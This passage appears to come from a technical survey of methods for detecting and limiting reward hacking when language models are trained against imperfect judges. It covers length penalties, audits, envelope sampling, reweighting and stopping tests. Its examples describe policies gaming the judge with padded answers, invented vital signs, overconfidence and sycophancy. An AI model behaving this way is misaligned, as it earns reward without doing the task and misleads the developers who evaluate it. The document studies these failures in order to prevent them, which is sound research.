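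Every setting had only one training run, except for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with half the criteria dropped, where two runs had late scores of 26.2% and 23.1%. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the medical gain in the table. The science gain of 6 to 7 points is more convincing.

Many rubrics also contain several criteria that test the same thing. If three criteria are duplicates, dropping each independently with a probability of 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. Yang and colleagues report that block dropout added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the late scores across three model sizes and both subjects. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, where ordinary dropout was 1.1 points better in the other pair of runs.

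### When removing one bias strengthens another

Developers who know that a reward model overrates long answers often subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues show that the policy may then exploit a different error, an effect they call reward bias substitution. This can happen because the features that a reward model overrates are often correlated. For instance, longer answers tend to contain more hedging, so a penalty on length can also make answers sound more confident. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, nothing in the reward corrects this change.

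They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general instructions, using the reward

$$r = r_{\text{model}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those at the highest penalty.

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
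| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and neither did a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

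How it did so is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. But the penalty might also have hurt accuracy directly by cutting words that helped the model reach the right answer, and raised confidence as a side effect. Comparing different values of $\lambda$ can't separate these explanations, because higher penalties would do more damage under either one. Training on the length penalty without a reward model would help, since any rise in confidence would then have to come from the penalty alone.

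In a second test, Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction that fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it. They corrected five reward models this way and used each to pick the best of several answers. Across all answers pooled together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Quality improved in some cases and declined in others. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The correlation among answers to the same question is the relevant measure, because selection and GRPO both compare answers to the same question.

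Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases. With five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting. With another twelve, the policy earned more true reward, but the published results didn't cover other biases well enough to rule out a shift to them. With the remaining 13, the policy's true reward was not measured.

### How far the impossibility result reaches

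Lamparth and colleagues prove that some audits cannot distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited output. Their proof changes only the starting policy and holds the audit data, proxy, correction and true reward fixed. The audit scores are therefore identical, but the trained policies are better in some cases and worse in others.

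In a simplified version, each answer has three numerical features: length, confidence and quality. The proxy is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length from the proxy. Suppose that under the starting policy these features are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and that length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, removing length changes average confidence by $-\rho/\beta$ and the average true reward by $-\sigma/\beta$. The table uses invented correlations and $\beta = 1$.

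| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Genuine success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement that hides a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

We can't tell which row applies from audited answers that came from a public benchmark or an older model. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. In practice, an audit of old outputs may still catch many bad corrections, but it can't certify that a correction is good.

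The argument also requires that the audited answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy, an auditor can measure $\rho$ and $\sigma$ directly and tell the four rows apart. More generally, someone who knew the true reward and proxy score of every answer the starting policy might give could use the exponential formula to calculate the trained policy's true reward. Lamparth and colleagues themselves link the blind spot to audit data that differ from the starting policy's outputs, and reward-model benchmarks normally use such data.

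This calculation has the same coverage problem when labels are limited. In the running example, if an audit of 50 starting answers includes no padded ones, the predicted true reward at $\beta = 0.05$ is 0.80, but the actual true reward is 0.63.

Audits that check only rankings also miss the scale of the reward, even when they cover the right outputs. The raw judge and its straight-line correction rank every pair of answers identically, but at $\beta = 0.05$ they lead to true rewards of 0.633 and 0.721, respectively. Scale matters because multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

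A companion theorem states that, to tell whether the correction succeeded, it is sufficient to train one policy with it and another without it, then compare their true rewards and their average values for every other feature that might be exploited. This is close to true by definition, because Lamparth and colleagues define success and failure by those same quantities. The comparison also requires true labels on the new policies' outputs and a list of features to watch, so a shift to a feature not on the list would go unnoticed.

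### Telling improvement from exploitation

A rising proxy score is compatible with both, and so is high accuracy on old labelled answers. As with shaping rewards, the clearest warning is a true reward that falls while the proxy keeps rising. Detecting this requires comparing expert grades for random samples of the policy's answers at several checkpoints.

This comparison can be slow to detect a problem. Between $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in the running example, the true reward drops by only 0.013, and making that drop twice its standard error would take about 1,200 expert grades at each checkpoint. The judge's average error changes faster, from almost zero to overrating answers by 0.06, which about 100 paired labels per checkpoint can show. But a rise in the judge's score relative to the expert's is only a warning, because it also rose by about 0.05 between the starting policy and $\beta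 = 0.2$, while the true reward was still improving.

Some signs of this shift can be detected without an expert. For example, the share of padded answers rises from 5% to 11% between the same two checkpoints, and a program can count these answers once someone has described the type. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting policy from a different model family. Changes in these features have to be checked against true grades, because good types of answer can become more common too. Detailed answers, for instance, rise from 38% to 74% of the output by $\beta = 0.1$.

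In the medical experiment, Yang and colleagues compared the two judges' verdicts on each criterion at step 600. Without dropout, the training judge accepted 41.5% of all criteria when the stronger judge rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Random mistakes would be less lopsided, although a lenient judge could produce the same pattern without any exploitation. Where dropout raised the stronger judge's scores, the gains were largest on criteria about clinical content, such as taking the patient's context into account, and smaller on criteria about communication. This is less suspicious than an improvement confined to layout and tone would be.

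Experts who can't recognise the errors can't detect exploitation, however many answers they grade. Planting known errors in some of those answers tests whether the experts notice them. Questions with known answers can also reveal exploitation, even when they differ from the training task. The open trivia questions revealed the damage from the length penalty this way, without anyone grading the model's longer answers.

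## Choosing which outputs get true labels, and when to stop training

Experts can catch an error only if it appears in the answers they grade. A developer who can get a few hundred answers graded can sample them from the starting policy, the latest policy, or a wider range of answers that further training might make common.

### Letting the judge do the searching

In the running example, an expert has to grade about 150 random answers from the starting policy to have a 95% chance of seeing a padded one. Suppose the developer generates the same 150 answers, splits them into three groups of 50, and asks the expert to grade only the answer with the highest judge score in each group. Padded answers have the highest scores, so the top answer is padded whenever its group contains one. The expert then has the same 95% chance of seeing a padded answer after grading only three.

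Training on the judge has a similar effect. At a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, 27% of the policy's answers are padded, and ten grades are enough. A lower penalty also exposes rarer errors. Training on the uncorrected judge cuts the number of grades required for the answers with invented sources from about 300,000 to about 560 at $\beta = 0.02$ and 42 at $\beta = 0.01$.

Labeling only high-scoring outputs finds answers that the judge overrates but misses those it underrates. If the judge scored detailed answers 0.5 instead of 0.8, they would fall from 38% of the output to 0.6% at $\beta = 0.05$. The mistake would then rarely show up in labels from the trained policy, though it would show up at once in labels from the starting policy. Reward repair partly avoids this problem by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy.

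### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a sampling rule that covers both kinds of error. They assume that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie within a set distance of the judge's score. Many rewards satisfy that condition, and training on each would produce a different policy. The rule, called envelope sampling, favours any answer that at least one of those policies would produce often:

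1. Train a policy on the judge at the intended $\beta$.
2. Consider every reward whose difference from the judge has a standard deviation of at most $V$ on that policy's answers and a range of at most $S$.
3. For each answer, find the highest probability that any policy trained on one of these rewards would give it.
4. Divide these maximum probabilities by their sum, and draw the answers to label from the result.

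Nobody has to train all these policies, because step 3 has an exact formula. If the judge-trained policy gives an answer probability $s$, the maximum is

$$\bar\pi = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-u/\beta}}, \qquad u = \min\left\{\frac{V}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\; S\right\}$$

Here $u$ is the largest amount by which a permitted reward can raise that one answer above the rest.

Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the regret, which is the shortfall in true reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, compared with training on the true reward itself. If labelled answers come from a distribution $\rho$, then

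$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(\rho)\; \text{Var}_\rho(r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{corrected}})$$

The variance measures how much error remains after the correction. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio between an answer's maximum probability and its probability of being drawn for labelling. The envelope minimizes this factor.

The table treats each kind of answer in the running example as a single output. It uses $\beta = 0.05$ and the smallest limits that include the expert's grades ($V = 0.31$, $S = 0.8$).

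| Source of the labelled answers | Concise | Detailed | Padded | Coverage factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 38% | 2% | 50 |
| Policy trained on the judge | 2% | 71% | 27% | 49 |
| Envelope | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 |

The judge-trained policy covers padded answers well but has almost stopped writing concise ones, so its coverage factor is nearly as bad as the starting policy's. The reward limits are so wide that each of the three kinds of answer would dominate under some permitted reward, and the envelope samples all three equally.

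In practice, nobody knows how far the judge is from the truth, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption usually can't be verified. The envelope also minimises a bound on the regret, not the regret itself.

They also count labels in a simple model with one good output and $K$ bad ones that the judge overrates. The starting policy produces a bad output with total probability $\epsilon$, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Finding all the bad outputs takes on the order of $K \log K$ labels when outputs are sampled from the envelope, and no other distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Sampling from the starting policy takes about $1/\epsilon$ times as many labels, or 50 times as many if $\epsilon$ is 2%.

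### Tests of envelope sampling

In the more realistic test, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and Qwen3-8B scored them for completeness. This judge gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other exact readings, although the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the "true" grades in place of physicians. For each sampling method, another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight graded notes, and Qwen3-4B then trained on the revised scores.

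Before training, 1.6% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs, and average quality was 0.651. When the eight graded notes came from the starting policy, 128 updates raised that rate to 19.8% and lowered quality to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the rate was 1.0% and quality was 0.658 after the same number of updates, so the envelope labels prevented damage but hardly improved the notes.

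Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried labelling the judge-trained policy's notes directly. The next table gives the results after 64 updates.

| Source of the eight graded notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.589 | 29 of 192 |
| Policy trained on the judge | 0.680 | 1 of 192 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 |

The simpler method did at least as well, unsurprisingly, because the envelope's settings were so mild that 17 of the 24 notes it selected over three runs were also selected by the simpler method. The difference from the starting policy is also less clear than it seems, because with three rubrics per method, it could depend heavily on the wording the editing model happened to choose. Both rubrics in the pair the paper prints warn against invented readings, but the one based on the starting policy's notes reduces the vital-signs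 score, while the envelope one sets it to zero.

In the second test, the judge rewarded agreement with a user who believed a wrong answer to a trivia question. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, so Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the effect of training exactly. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 true labels, the error rate was 33.5% when the labeled outputs came from the starting policy, 4.8% when they came from the judge-trained policy and 2.1% when they came from the envelope.

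The envelope had its clearest advantage in simulations where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The judge-trained policy mostly produced the most overrated one, so labelling its outputs corrected only that error, while labelling outputs drawn from the envelope exposed all four. But these simulations could draw from the envelope directly. Drawing from the judge-trained policy instead and rejecting most of its outputs would have taken between 240,000 and 13 million draws per label, and there is no practical way yet to sample from the envelope with language models at such settings.

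### Collecting labels in rounds

Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, finds several errors by fixing them one at a time. People compare the latest policy's answers, the reward model trains on the new comparisons, and the policy trains again. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and Touvron and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to train Meta's Llama 2 models.

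In the running example, grading two outputs at $\beta = 0.02$ is very likely to expose the padded answers. After the correction lowers their score and the policy trains again, answers with invented sources make up 4.5% of the output, and another 65 grades have a 95% chance of including one. That is far fewer than 300,000 grades, but each round requires another training run and more expert time.

### Reweighting old labels

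Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to update the reward model without collecting new labels. They train the policy for a while, then refit the reward model to the original preferences, using the same kind of weights as debiased DPO. A pair of answers gets more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to write them.

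This helps when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the model can then be accurate on the outputs the policy now produces. An example is the straight-line correction with each of the earlier 50 grades, one of them for a padded answer, weighted by how much more common that kind of answer has become at $\beta = 0.05$.

| Kind of answer | Expert | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
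|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.53 |
| Detailed | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Padded | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

The weighted line correctly ranks detailed answers above padded ones, but it greatly overrates concise answers, which the current policy has almost stopped writing. A policy trained on this reward from the beginning would therefore write concise answers. To limit such errors, Ackermann and colleagues measure the KL penalty from the latest policy, where the new reward model should be most accurate.

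If none of the 50 grades is for a padded answer, reweighting doesn't change the line, because the line already fits every grade exactly, and it still gives padded answers 0.85. Even when a few of the old labels are for outputs like the new ones, the estimate can be poor. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight and whose sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. With a largest weight of 25, keeping that term the same takes 625 times as many labels as with a largest weight of 1.

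The main experiments tested the method on summarization, using a large reward model both to label outputs and to evaluate the results. A policy based on Pythia 1B, a small open model, beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO training. The win rate rose to 71.4% with one refit of the reward model and 73.6% with two, averaged over three runs.

Reweighting may account for little of this gain. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO scored 59.6% and the full method with one refit scored 68.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty without refitting the reward model scored 67.5%. Better evidence for reweighting comes from a small two-dimensional problem that used the weights without that exponent. There, repeated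 refits brought the policy close to the best possible one, while ordinary training stalled.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an extra input and refits a small part of the reward model at every training step. R2M uses no new true labels. For each question, it treats the answer with the highest current score as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. Huang and colleagues report that R2M raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2 to 8.0 points. In the running example, though, the winner would be a padded answer whenever there was one, so the update would reinforce the judge's mistake.

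### Choosing questions for an answer key

In mathematics, a true label can be the correct answer to a question, which can then be used to grade every attempt at that question. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) choose during training which questions should get true labels. For the other questions, votes can replace the correct answer, as in TraPO.

They measure the value of a key by how much it would change the update. For each question, they calculate the GRPO weights of the attempts once with the true key and once with the majority answer, and take the distance between the two lists of weights. If the majority is right, the distance is zero and a key would be wasted. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer:

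| Correct attempts among the other three | Distance between the weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 5.66 |

An answer key is most valuable when the model often finds the right answer but more of its attempts agree on a wrong one. In the last row, the two lists of weights are exact opposites. When no attempt is correct, an answer key can only stop the model from learning the wrong answer.

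Calculating this distance requires the key, so the method, CARE, predicts the distance instead. A small classifier first estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the model's hidden states, the lengths of the attempts and how their answers cluster. CARE trains on the majority answers rated most reliable. For the remaining questions, a second classifier predicts how many of the outvoted attempts are correct, which determines the distance. CARE obtains keys for the questions with the largest predicted distances, up to 20% of all questions, and drops the rest. Each new key also helps train the classifiers.

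The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The methods with 20% of the keys, except CARE, train on votes for all the other questions.

| Keys used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, with the largest true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
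| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Randomly chosen keys barely helped, because wrong votes on the other 80% of questions still dominated training. CARE can only estimate the true distance, yet it beat selection by the true distance itself, so dropping doubtful votes must account for much of its advantage. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the competing selection methods improved when trained only on the questions with keys. On the smallest model, CARE with keys for 40% of the questions matched training on all keys.

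### How far a given number of labels can take the policy

More labels should allow the policy to move further from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much further. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that has moved a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting policy, guided by $n$ comparisons, can gain at most

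$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pn)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ answers, about $2pn$ of them relevant, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. With $p = 0.01$, the limit is 2.5$\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and 3.9$\sigma$ for 100,000.

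The formula suggests a divergence budget (a maximum KL divergence) that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $n$. Ten times as many comparisons raise the upper limit on a useful budget by 2.3. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable depends on the logarithm of $\sqrt{n}$, which supports an increase of only about 1.2.

In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the true-reward gains. It fitted better than formulas proportional to $n$ or $\sqrt n$.

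A budget based on this formula does not guarantee safety. In the running example, 50 comparisons with $p = 1$ would give a budget of $\log 101 = 4.6$. The policy trained on the judge at $\beta = 0.02$ has a divergence of 3.2, well within that budget, yet 89% of its answers are padded. The model behind the formula does not include a judge that gives high scores to answers nobody has compared. The budget is therefore more useful for deciding how much to extend training after collecting more labels than for choosing the first stopping point.

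### Keeping a separate audit sample

Deciding when to stop training requires an audit sample, a random set of the current policy's answers whose true grades are not used to fit the correction. Labels chosen to find errors give a biased estimate of the average. So do answer keys chosen by CARE and human labels collected where AI labels are doubtful.

Even labels on randomly chosen answers understate the correction's error once it has been fitted to them, because it also fits their noise. If a linear correction estimates 10 numbers from 50 noisy grades, its average squared error is about 80% of the noise variance on those grades and about 120% on fresh grades of similar answers. The gap is larger for the straight line fitted without padded answers, which has zero error on its own labels and an error of 0.65 on padded answers.

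An audit sample used to choose a checkpoint can't also give an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's quality. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, and each gets 110 grades with a standard deviation of 0.18. The highest of the five averages will be about 0.02 too high on average, so the chosen checkpoint needs fresh grades for its final estimate. After a decision, the old audit grades can go into the next correction, as long as the next audit uses new ones.

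### A stopping test

Suppose padded answers rise from 2% to 12% of the output between two checkpoints, while concise and detailed answers keep their relative shares. The mean judge score rises from 0.682 to 0.704, but the mean true reward falls from 0.728 to 0.674.

To detect the fall, an expert grades $n$ random answers at each checkpoint, and the developer compares the averages. The variance of the grades is 0.0080 at the first checkpoint and 0.0328 at the second. For a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the required number is

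$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0080 + 0.0328)}{0.054^2} \approx 110$$

With only 20 grades at each checkpoint, the test would detect the fall about 22% of the time, so a non-significant result from a small audit is little reason to continue training. Using the judge's scores as a control variate, with a separate coefficient for each checkpoint, reduces the number of grades needed to about 95.

Real audits need more than 110 grades per checkpoint. If grades also vary within each kind of answer, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the number rises to about 330. Frequent testing also raises it, because ten independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per test cuts that chance to about 5% but raises the original 110 grades to about 190.

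With a budget of 500 grades, auditing the starting policy and two later checkpoints at 110 grades each leaves 170 for finding and correcting errors. A developer who can't run more audits should schedule the two later ones where a fall is most likely, for instance after the judge's scores or the length of the answers change sharply. If the test shows a fall while the judge's score is still rising, the developer can return to the earlier checkpoint and use the padded answers from the audit to improve the correction before training again.
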